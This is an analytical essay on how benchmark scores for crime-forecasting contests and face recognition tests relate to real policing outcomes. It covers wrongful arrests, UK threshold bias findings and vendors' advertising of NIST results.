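White and colleagues noted in their official paper that none of their simple demographic forecasts received a fairness penalty, because all of them were below 0.5 and so predicted that nobody would be arrested. They did not mention that winners had reached the same result on purpose, although Wheeler had already written about it, as had Mohler and Porter. Entries with no penalty took half of the 30 top-five places in the fairness categories. The results do not show how many of these entries used a cap,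 and some may have had equal error rates for other reasons. The other half had small penalties, so capping was not the only way to place.

NIJ took some account of the criticism. White and colleagues called for further work on what the fairness results meant, and NIJ published the winners' papers, including the one from SAS. NIJ's later review of those papers, *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, has a section headed "A Better Score May Not Practically Matter". NIJ also brought winners together to advise practitioners on risk assessment, and published their recommendations in January 2024. This is a reasonable use of a contest, but it does not come close to showing that the winning software was ready for parole officers to use.

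### What happened to the winning models and to predictive policing

Before the 2021 contest, NIJ said its results would provide "critical information" to the departments that supervise people on parole. Neither its summary of the results nor White and colleagues' paper names a department that adopted a winning model. Jegede and colleagues also found nothing on NIJ's summary page about how anyone would use the results. Hunt's account of the Portland contest mentions no police department that adopted a model from it. A department may have borrowed a method without announcing it, and MCHawks published its code partly so that others could build equally accurate models cheaply. But these accounts provide no evidence that either contest changed how officers patrol or supervise people.

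Several American cities stopped using predictive policing or banned it, for reasons that had little to do with contest scores. In April 2020 the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol's software. The chief cited the cost during the pandemic, though activists had campaigned against the programme for years and the department's inspector general had been unable to establish whether it worked. Two months later Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's first customers, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its leaders were concerned about racial bias, and the ban came during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. New Orleans and Oakland passed their own bans within the next seven months. The EU later prohibited some predictions about individuals.

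A higher PAI would probably not have changed many minds in Santa Cruz. If past calls and arrests reflect where police have concentrated their attention, officers following a more accurate forecast of those records will return to the same neighbourhoods more reliably. In Los Angeles, however, good evidence might have mattered, because the city did not know whether the software reduced crime. NIJ's contest had not tested that, and doing so would have required a field trial comparing areas where police followed the forecasts with similar areas where they did not.

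PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, but demand for crime forecasts continued. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, took over some of Geolitica's engineers and technology, and already had its own product for planning patrols.

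## Why good test scores have not prevented failures in police use

Face recognition has had far more rigorous testing than crime forecasting, and the leading algorithms now make few errors on good photographs. American police have still wrongly arrested at least 15 people after relying on incorrect face recognition results, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 13 July on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man.

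Two more cases have come to light since. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man caught up in an investigation by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective who arrested him in 2024 for cheque fraud, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

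Other counts differ. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists put the number of documented cases at nine or more, while News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) attributes a figure of more than two dozen to Dillon's attorneys. The figure of 15 is easier to check because the complaint names almost everyone it counts. All of these numbers are probably too low, since cases can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams was held in custody in 2021 at the request of Maryland police, but her case became public only in April 2026.

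### From a security camera to a jail cell

Dillon's case shows how much happens between a face recognition search and an arrest. Most of the details are his lawyers' allegations. In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran surveillance pictures of the man through face recognition software, which listed Dillon as a possible match. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never been to the town.

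The pictures in the failed police searches were grainy, unlike most of those in vendor tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a leading algorithm misses about 1 in 500 matches between mugshots, but about 1 in 30 when the search picture comes from a kiosk camera, which is still a fairly easy setting. Testers have trouble measuring accuracy on worse pictures, because large collections of them rarely come with reliable records of who they show. Police also search with material that no vendor test was designed for, including artists' sketches, according to the Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*.

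A test may also leave out the gallery that police search. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) identifies the software as the statewide system that the Pinellas County sheriff runs. By 2022 that system held more than 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driver's licence photographs, while NIST's mugshot test uses up to 12 million faces. A larger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but also more likely to include a close lookalike.

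A low-ranked algorithm was probably not the cause. The Florida system runs software from Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Idemia advertised first place in NIST's mugshot test in 2026. Florida may have been using an older version, but using a top vendor's software did not prevent Dillon's arrest.

Police described the result as a 93% match, which is easy to misread as a 93% chance of guilt. The Sheriff's Office called the score "a probability rating" of how similar two patterns are. When Action News Jax asked what percentage investigators consider high enough to pursue a lead, the office said it was still working on an answer.

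Somebody then has to decide whether a candidate is worth investigating. Vendor tests mostly leave this person out, and people are not very good at the job. According to the complaint, professional face examiners make errors about 30% of the time on average in simulated searches. The Policing Project adds that people tend to trust a machine's suggestion too much and recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others. The reviewer also sees the hardest cases, because a stranger the software picked out for his close resemblance to the suspect will probably look like the suspect to a human too.

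The same resemblance makes the next safeguard, the photo line-up, less reliable. Jacksonville Beach police showed a line-up that included Dillon's photograph to a restaurant employee who had not seen the crime, and the employee picked Dillon. The other people in such a line-up are chosen because they resemble the candidate, not the culprit, so the candidate is usually the closest match to the culprit.

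Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the software's candidate is guilty, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If the witness picks an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a positive identification raises the chance of guilt from 20% to 60%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, the chance of guilt rises only to 23%, although the officer hears the same answer from the witness.

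Other evidence could have cleared Dillon. A McDonald's employee had said the man was a regular customer. A search of licence plate cameras found none of Dillon's vehicles in the area around the time of the incident. According to the complaint, the officer left these facts out of his warrant application. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond before prosecutors dropped the charges.

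The department's written policy treated search results only as leads, but it did not specify how good the image had to be, what corroboration an officer needed, or what to tell the judge about the search.

### Other arrests and where they went wrong

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. They had run a face recognition search on a poor surveillance picture. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a person would struggle to tell whether that picture and Williams's photograph showed the same man. As in Dillon's case, police then used a photo line-up that the false match had tainted.

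In St. Louis, police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded man whose face was partly hidden. They arrested Christopher Gatlin for a brutal assault based on the result, with no corroborating evidence. The ACLU dates the arrest to August 2021 and the Federation of American Scientists to 2020. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name. The clearest failure was searching with that picture at all, since nobody should have expected it to produce a reliable identification.

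Jalil Richardson's case is harder to blame on carelessness. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office was investigating the sale of a stolen vehicle, and its software gave Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, a score of 85%. The victim and his or her brother had each spent about half an hour with the seller, and both picked Richardson from photo line-ups. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it would normally be after such a long look at a suspect, because the software had selected Richardson for his resemblance to the seller.

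Richardson was at work in North Carolina at the time, and his timesheets proved it. He says investigators never checked whether he had been in Florida. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, and says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

### Live face recognition in London

British police use face recognition to search photographs after a crime and to scan crowds for people on a watch list. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) reports that an independent review of early crowd-scanning trials by London's Metropolitan Police could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. Some of the unconfirmed matches may have been correct, but a confirmed rate of 19% is far below what people might expect of a product with near-perfect test scores.

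The force later obtained Home Office money to test its software in operational conditions. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, evaluated it for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces. The laboratory's *Equitability study* (2023) covers live scanning, searches after a crime, and searches that an officer starts with a phone. For live scanning, the laboratory found settings at which differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant. It found no demographic variation in the other two uses, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*.

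This was more useful than a general accuracy score because it gave police a setting they could adopt. It is also consistent with the earlier trials. If few wanted people walk past, most alerts can be wrong even at a low false positive rate, as in the watch-list example.

Canmetin and colleagues point out that the study under-represented people aged 12 to 18 and left out younger children. It also could not ensure that officers would handle a false alert well. In 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime. Thompson says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

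### A higher threshold that lasted a month

The strongest evidence on whether a test changes practice comes from another British system. Police across the UK use software from the German company Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory.

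The National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and some police cadets. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs. The person was in the gallery for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table, from the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), shows the results with a threshold. The false positive columns give the share of searches for absent people that returned someone.

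| Threshold | People in gallery found | False positives: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

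At a match threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was almost 100 times the 0.1% rate for white women. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software still missed people at unequal rates. It found 98% of the Asian people who were in the gallery, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

A false positive puts people whose photographs are in the gallery at risk, not the unknown person in the search picture. Being in the gallery does not mean someone has committed a crime, because police also keep photographs of people they arrested but never charged.

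Police learned of these differences well before the public did. A minister told Parliament that the laboratory gave the Home Office its draft findings in March 2024 (Jones, 2026, *Police*). According to internal documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*), police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. This significantly reduced the bias, according to the same documents.

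But the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from about 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

The forces' concern was legitimate, because a missed match may leave a serious crime unsolved. But the fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many good leads they lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If the same had been true of real searches, most of the lists that disappeared would have contained only innocent people. Real search images are worse, however, so correct matches get lower scores and a high threshold discards more of them. Police could have checked a sample of the lost leads against cases they had since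 solved, but Wilding and Boffey report no such check.

The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office said that at the operational setting, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups were large. This suggests that police went back to a setting known to have a substantial bias.

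The test may also understate the number of false positives, because the real gallery is about 100 times as large. If comparisons were independent, a false positive rate of 0.2% with 180,000 images would rise to about 19% with 19 million. This is only a rough guide, because false matches tend to cluster on particular faces, and the real gallery probably doesn't have equal numbers of Asian, Black and white photographs, as the test gallery did.

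The public got the results on 4 December 2025, 21 months after the Home Office saw the draft. Even the data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The test did have some lasting effects. The Home Office bought a new algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation, and police reissued their training and guidance. The government also asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone. But in a test of this size, "no significant variation" is less reassuring than it sounds. At a threshold of 0.85, the old algorithm's false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, and the laboratory did not consider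 the variation at that threshold statistically significant.

Cognitec also complained, fairly, that police had not installed a better version of its software. They were running version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and the company says its upgrades greatly reduced the bias.

### Whether human review makes up for the bias

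The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at every potential match before police act on it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. The APCC, which represents England and Wales's elected police and crime commissioners, nevertheless concluded that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

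In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, describes the case. Facial recognition software had matched Choudhury with a man on security footage who, he said, looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Police held him for almost ten hours, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary.

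Thames Valley Police defended the arrest by saying that officers had made their own visual assessment after the match. The Home Office relies on that safeguard, and it failed in this case. The force also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". His photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out.

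One case doesn't show how often reviewers fail. They presumably reject many wrong candidates, and police would make far more wrongful arrests if they didn't. But the laboratory's test excluded human review, so the Home Office could not use it to show that review removes the bias.

### Solved cases and the argument that police are to blame

Face recognition also helps solve crimes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York police made 2,878 arrests with its help in the first five years of use. In 2023 the FBI and a child protection organisation used it to identify or arrest 68 suspected traffickers, and police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. A match to a missing child is also easier to check than a match to a burglary suspect, because the family can usually confirm it before a mistake harms anyone.

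Dividing the 15 or 17 known errors by the thousands of arrests would not give an error rate, even if the errors look few by comparison. New York's total counts arrests, not convictions, and it doesn't show how many of the people arrested were guilty or how many of the guilty would have been caught anyway. The known errors include only people who managed to prove the mistake and make it public.

Many defenders of the technology accept that the arrests were wrong but blame the officers. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office told Good Morning America that "facial recognition results are never 'matches'" and that liability rests solely with any officer who treats a result as grounds for arrest (*Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition*, 2026). The trade press largely agrees. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026)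 attributes the failures to officers treating candidates as probable cause instead of leads.

A phone call to an employer might have kept Richardson out of jail, and ordinary police work should have cleared Dillon. Witnesses also picked innocent people out of line-ups long before face recognition existed. But without the software, no detective in Jacksonville would have had a reason to suspect a crab fisherman in Fort Myers. The search produced a plausible-looking stranger from among millions of people, and officers and witnesses then made predictable mistakes.

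The argument from misuse also weakens the case for relying on tests. If most of the harm comes from officers treating leads as proof, a better algorithm will produce fewer false leads but won't stop officers from making arrests based on the rest. A rule about evidence would address that directly. In Osorio's case, the federal judge ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge refused to dismiss the suit against the detective. Osorio's police department already had a policy against relying on a match alone, but it had not prevented the arrest.

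### What fuller testing would involve

The Policing Project distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology test, such as NIST's, measures the algorithm alone. A scenario test measures the whole system, including the people who use it, in a simulation of real use. An operational test measures an agency's system with that agency's own images, gallery, settings and reviewers.

Scenario tests can reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security sponsored one on travellers wearing face masks and found that errors were more common, on average, for people with darker skin. Suppliers could see from the results that they needed to fix the problem.

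Stanford HAI's 2020 white paper proposes a protocol for agencies that want to use face recognition in a new setting. An agency would label a sample of its own images and test the software on them, because accuracy can fall when images differ from those in the benchmark. It would also study how its staff respond to the results, since two agencies with the same software may treat a weak match differently.

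An agency could test police searches using images from old cases in which DNA or other strong evidence had identified the culprit. It could remove the culprit from the gallery in half the trials, without telling the reviewers, and count how often they still chose somebody. The test would need many trials, because even if reviewers made no wrong choices in 300 searches, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, and 1% of Britain's 25,000 monthly searches is 250. Solved cases may also have better images than unsolved ones, which would make the results too optimistic.

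Field results can reveal problems that a laboratory is unlikely to find. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that only about 2% of Scottish police searches produced a match, and that many of the custody photographs were too poor to use. The National Physical Laboratory had found nearly everyone it searched for, using good photographs on both sides of the comparison.

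Several bodies could require such tests. The Policing Project wants legislatures to let police buy only from vendors whose software does well on NIST's tests across demographic groups. It suggests that Congress ask NIST or the Justice Department to set up scenario tests, because they cost too much for most police departments. It also suggests that every agency using the technology undergo an operational test. No standard method for operational tests existed when the Policing Project wrote, and it proposed that states convene experts to develop one or hire independent testers. In Britain, the Home Office buys the national software and could make a tested threshold compulsory.

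Whoever requires the test would also have to decide what happens after a bad result. British police chiefs had a detailed test and a setting shown to reduce the bias, but they were free to change the setting back.

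## How sellers, buyers and lobbyists use test results

The British test results took 21 months to reach the public. Companies publicise good scores much faster, usually as a rank or a percentage without the details of the test. Customers, officials and lobbyists may then cite these scores to support a product, a setting or a policy that nobody tested.

### Clearview AI's first NIST score

American police had used Clearview AI's face search for more than two years before any outside body tested its algorithm, according to a New York Times article quoted in Techdirt's *Clearview Finally Submits AI For Independent Testing* (2021). In NIST's first results for Clearview, published in October 2021, the algorithm recognised 99.81% of matching pairs of visa photographs and 99.76% of matching pairs of mugshots.

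Clearview AI (2021) announced that the results of this one-to-one test verified the accuracy of its "revolutionary platform", and its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, called them "an unmistakable validation". But Clearview sells one-to-many searches of more than 10 billion photographs from the internet.

In Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*, Ton-That gave two reasons for taking the one-to-one test. Until that August, NIST had required a passing one-to-one score before a company could enter the one-to-many test, and only the one-to-one test reported results by race. These are good reasons to take the test, but it still doesn't measure how well the search engine works. Ton-That also said the company was still "in the process of rolling out" the tested algorithm, so some police were presumably using an older one.

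The claim lost detail as Clearview repeated it. The original announcement identified the test as one-to-one. A sponsored version on Police1, a news site for police officers, left this out of the sentence reporting the results. In a January 2022 announcement about a patent, Clearview said its algorithm ranked "No. 1 in the U.S. in all categories", without saying which test it meant. The company had also claimed to rank in the world's top five for mugshots, but Biometric Update found that it ranked 11th.

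Later in 2021 Clearview entered the one-to-many test, which Ton-That said "best reflects what our product is built to do". Clearview reported that its algorithm had found the right mugshot in a gallery of 12 million photographs 99.85% of the time, and that it ranked in the world's top ten in every category. This was much better evidence for its product, but the 99.85% figure leaves out false positives.

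Clearview's own gallery was also more than 800 times as large, so at the same threshold a search could produce roughly 800 times as many false matches. Clearview would have to raise the threshold to offset that, and the software would then miss more of the people police were looking for.

Biometric Update's article about Clearview's first score also reported that Australia's privacy regulator had ordered the company to stop collecting Australians' face data and destroy what it held. The regulator objected that Clearview had collected the data without consent, which more accurate matching would not have changed.

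### A disputed rank in Lockport

The school district in Lockport, New York, wanted cameras that would recognise people on a watch list and detect guns. In August 2019 the head of SN Technologies, the Canadian seller, told officials that its face recognition algorithm had ranked 49th out of 139 in NIST's tests for racial bias. The company licensed the algorithm from a French firm, id3 Technologies. But Vice's *Facial Recognition Company Lied to School District About its Racist Tech* (2020) reported that, according to NIST's Patrick Grother, the agency had never tested an id3 algorithm matching the seller's description.

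Grother told a lawyer for the district about the problem in 2019. An accounting firm the district had hired to check the claims found more errors that October. SN Technologies had said that, in NIST's tests, the algorithm misidentified Black men twice as often as white men and Black women 10 times as often. The accountants put the figures at four and 16 times. The state education department approved the system in November, and Lockport switched it on in January 2020.

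SN Technologies denied misleading anyone and said a human would check every alert. It also said the accountants had verified that the system was more than 99.9% accurate for every race and gender. A spokesperson had earlier said 98% to 99%, according to the local public radio station WBFO (2020). Parents could not tell from either figure how often the system might mistake a pupil for someone on the watch list without also knowing the threshold and the separate rates for misses and false alerts.

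The public test helped here because it gave Grother and the accountants something to check the seller's claims against, but it did not stop the purchase. Even the company's own figures showed a tenfold gap for Black women, so the district did not need an expert to see the problem. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which represented parents in a lawsuit over the cameras, argues in *This Company Sold Schools Facial Recognition Tech It Knew Was Racist* that school districts are not equipped to weigh such claims. That may be true of most districts, but Lockport had expert advice and went ahead anyway.

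Other companies have promoted genuine scores while selling to schools. In 2023 Rank One Computing, now called ROC, publicised better results in NIST's one-to-many test while a West Virginia county prepared to extend a trial of ROC's software from one school to 19 more, according to Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition accuracy, efficiency scores as school expansion planned* (2023). A school would have to test the system on site to learn how often it would wrongly stop a parent at the door.

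### What TREC and NIST let participants say

NIST's publicity rules for TREC are very different from those for its face recognition tests. Every TREC participant must sign NIST's *Agreement Concerning Dissemination of TREC Results*, which bans advertisements that use the results and press releases about them to national or international media. Participants may not compare their scores on individual tests with those of other named teams, and any comparison between systems needs a test of statistical significance. If a team breaks the rules, NIST can exclude it from future conferences.

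NIST's *TREC Statement on Product Testing and Advertising* explains that TREC is "explicitly not a venue for commercial product tests". A company may enter a research prototype instead of the product it sells, or deliberately weaken one part of its system to study another. Its score may therefore be higher or lower than its commercial product would get.

The face recognition tests also accept prototypes, but companies have far more freedom to advertise the results. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), which covers the one-to-many test, NIST publishes every result under the developer's name. The developer may then use the results "for its own purposes" if it includes a link to the test's website and a set sentence saying that NIST is not endorsing any product or company. Clearview left that sentence out of its one-to-many announcement,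 and the agreement lists no penalty for omitting it.

NIST's rules on advertising used to be stricter. Its *Application to Participate in the FRVT 2012* (2012) let companies use their results but barred them from putting NIST's name on any related advertisement. The 2021 agreement has no such clause. A federal regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of results or reports*, still forbids NIST's testing customers from using its results in advertising to persuade people to buy a product. But the regulation deals with calibrations and tests of particular devices and doesn't mention face recognition contests.

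The required disclaimer that NIST endorses nobody probably does little good even when companies include it. ID R&D, which sells software for detecting fake faces, printed it just after stating that NIST's results reinforced its position as a leading provider. Readers who accept the disclaimer may still not know which task the company did well on.

There is a reasonable case for the looser policy. TREC is meant to get rivals to share their methods, and advertising could make them reluctant to try anything risky. The face recognition tests, however, are partly for buyers, so it would be odd to forbid sellers to mention them. The agencies behind the first vendor test planned to use the results as "a major factor" in procurement or development, according to the DoD Counterdrug Technology Development Program Office's *Application for Participating in Facial Recognition Vendor Test 2000*.

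TREC's rule for brochures and websites would be a good compromise. Participants may make accurate claims there if they state which measures the claims rest on and refer readers to the full results. A similar rule would have required Clearview to tell police that its first score came from comparing pairs of photographs.

### How public scores exposed IntelliVision's claims

IntelliVision, a California company, sold face recognition software for home security systems and smart home panels. From late 2018 to early 2024 it advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. It also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

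The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, challenged these claims in December 2024. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, none ranked among NIST's 100 best by false non-match rate as of 19 December 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The company had trained its software on images of only about 100,000 people and used technology to create variations of those images.

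IntelliVision settled, and the FTC announced the final order on 14 January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). The order forbids the company to misrepresent its software's accuracy or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. Any claim about accuracy or lack of bias must rest on "competent and reliable testing". The order lasts 20 years, and the company must record each test's date, method, results, and the number and source of the images and people in it, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). When the FTC announced the settlement, each violation of such an order could cost up to $51,744.

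This is a clear benefit of publishing scores by company name. Without NIST's results, the FTC would have had to run its own tests of IntelliVision's software and its competitors' to show that the claim of "one of the highest accuracy rates" was false. A ranking was the right evidence because IntelliVision had made a claim about its rank, but a low rank doesn't prove that a product is bad. In March 2026 an algorithm from Iris ID placed no higher than 112th in any category of the one-to-one test. In the category where it placed 112th, it missed only about 1% of matching pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

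The claim of zero bias was harder to judge because people disagree about what bias means. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) supported the complaint but did not accept that software is unbiased only if its error rates are equal for every group. He argued that because IntelliVision had not defined "bias", it needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might give the word, including equal error rates. This is a sensible rule for advertising, and it doesn't require a testing agency to settle what fairness is.

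Still, IntelliVision kept advertising for years after it first entered NIST's tests. The order also governs only the company's claims, not who uses its software or for what. A year earlier, the FTC had gone further and banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. That case concerned harm to customers in Rite Aid's stores, which NIST's scores would not have shown.

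### One study, used for and against bans

Both sides of the debate over bans could use NIST's 2019 demographic study because it found large racial gaps in many algorithms and no detectable gaps in a few. The International Biometrics + Identity Association, a trade group, said the data would "debunk" misleading arguments from privacy activists who wanted a ban. It emphasised the algorithms with no detectable gaps, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face-scan report*. It also pointed to five algorithms that were at least 99.9% accurate with good photographs and lighting.

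The association conceded that the worst algorithms had significant gaps, but argued that no government or company would use them because they performed so poorly. However, Lockport's schools and British police both used algorithms with large gaps.

The American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch reached the opposite conclusion on the day the study came out. In Privacy SOS's *New federal government study confirms face surveillance isn’t ready for primetime*, it cited the higher false positive rates for Black and Asian people, called for a statewide moratorium on government use, and argued that no agency should use technology that is "inherently racially biased".

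The word "inherently" goes too far, since a few one-to-many algorithms had no detectable gap. The post also treated NIST's study as confirming *Gender Shades*, an earlier study of a different task, classifying faces as male or female rather than recognising whose they are. But the ACLU was right that the largest gaps could matter a great deal to the people police search for, and that most states had no rules on the technology.

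The study probably changed few minds among the campaigners. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley, Somerville and Brookline had all banned government use before it appeared, and Alameda, California, had acted the night before. The ACLU begins its post by arguing that face surveillance is dangerous "when it works, and when it doesn't", so a better result would not have removed its main objection. Undecided lawmakers may have paid more attention to the findings.

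Later the argument moved from whether face recognition was biased to whether buyers could avoid the biased products. The Security Industry Association (SIA) told congressional leaders that organisations could do so using NIST's results, according to Biometric Update's *ACM public briefing emphasizes facial recognition risks, SIA argues for responsible policy*. The SIA also wanted rules on transparency, purpose and the deletion of data. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, replied in effect that high accuracy was not enough to make a system trustworthy. Its briefing advised treating systems as biased "absent evidence to the contrary". A good NIST result provides some of that evidence, at least for the algorithm and photographs that NIST tested.

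Gerchick and Cagle (2024), in *When it Comes to Facial Recognition*, made the ACLU's case against relying on a single score. They imagine a law letting police use any system that finds the right person in more than 98% of tests. Virginia had put a similar figure into law in 2022. A search can count as a success if the right person appears anywhere in a list of results that may contain hundreds of faces, and an officer may then pick somebody else. One algorithm from the Japanese company NEC found more than 98% of people in some of NIST's tests, but in others its false positive rate for Black men was over three times the rate for white men. A law could also limit false positives for each group, which would address the racial disparity but not the risk of an officer picking the wrong person from the list.

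### Whether government tests created the market

Some scholars argue that official tests promoted face recognition as well as measuring it. In *Our Biometric Future*, Gates (2011) attributes the technology's development to the priorities of companies, police and security agencies, and rejects the idea that its spread was inevitable. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Genevieve Fried make a similar argument about testing in *About Face*. The US government spent $6.5 million on FERET's collection of photographs and promoted research through competitions and grants. Academic interest grew, and commercial products followed. Raji and Fried conclude that the government supported the technology from the start to investigate crime and watch people.

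This is good evidence that public money helped build the industry. It is weaker evidence that the tests made the technology seem legitimate, because FERET gave researchers photographs they could not easily have obtained elsewhere, and better data can improve a product whether or not the test impresses anyone. The vendor test arrived after companies had begun selling, so it can't have created the market by itself, though it may have helped it grow.

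Raji and Fried also describe how companies choose figures that suit them. When researchers criticised Amazon's face recognition, the company reassessed it at a higher threshold and claimed better performance, although its police customers were using a much lower default. Those customers might have done well to use the higher threshold, but a score at that setting did not measure how the system performed at the one they used. Raji and Fried found NIST's accounts of where its test photographs came from to be among the most thorough in their survey.

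Canmetin and colleagues make the strongest claim about legitimation, calling NIST's benchmark "central to legitimizing the global rollout of facial recognition systems", including by London's Metropolitan Police. Companies and officials do cite the benchmark often. But showing that it is central would require at least a rough estimate of how many police forces would have held back without it, and Clearview's history suggests that some would not have. In July 2021, three months before Clearview received its first NIST score, GAO (2021) described how officers with Clearview accounts were already using them to try to identify unknown people.

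Before that score, Clearview had promoted its own "accuracy test". It said it had modelled the test on one in which the ACLU found that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. The ACLU's *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn’t Make Your Face Surveillance Product* objected that the two tests were very different. The ACLU had searched for lawmakers in a database of arrest photographs, so every match was false. Clearview had searched its own database, which by its own account contained the lawmakers' pictures. Its test could therefore show whether the software found people who were in the database, but not how often it would return a wrong match when the right person was missing.

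The main reply to the critics is that without public tests, buyers would have only the sellers' claims. SAIC, a contractor that tests biometric systems for the US government, told Maryland legislators in 2022 that vendors' claims did not always match real performance and that products varied a lot. Omaar (2022), of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, asked the White House for more independent public testing and for performance standards in government purchasing. Clearview's use of its first NIST score was misleading, but outsiders could look up which test it had taken and object.

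### How much buyers rely on scores

The best evidence that buyers use the scores comes from the trade press. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* reports that NIST evaluation is "often seen as table stakes" for public and private contracts, and that many contracts explicitly require it. Companies also spend time and money entering the tests and advertising their ranks, which suggests that they expect customers to care. But a contract that requires a company to have taken the test may not require a good score, so even the lowest-ranked product could meet the requirement.

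The Security Industry Association says that important US government programmes use the most accurate technologies. If so, large federal agencies may be choosing well, which is unsurprising, since they have specialists who can read NIST's tables. But this would not show that NIST's scores led to their choices, because the agencies can also run their own trials.

Smaller buyers seem less careful. Police departments bought Clearview's service without any independent score, and Lockport's schools had a warning from a NIST scientist. These cases can't show how common such purchases are, because they came to light when something went wrong, while a department that rejected a low-ranked product would not make the news.

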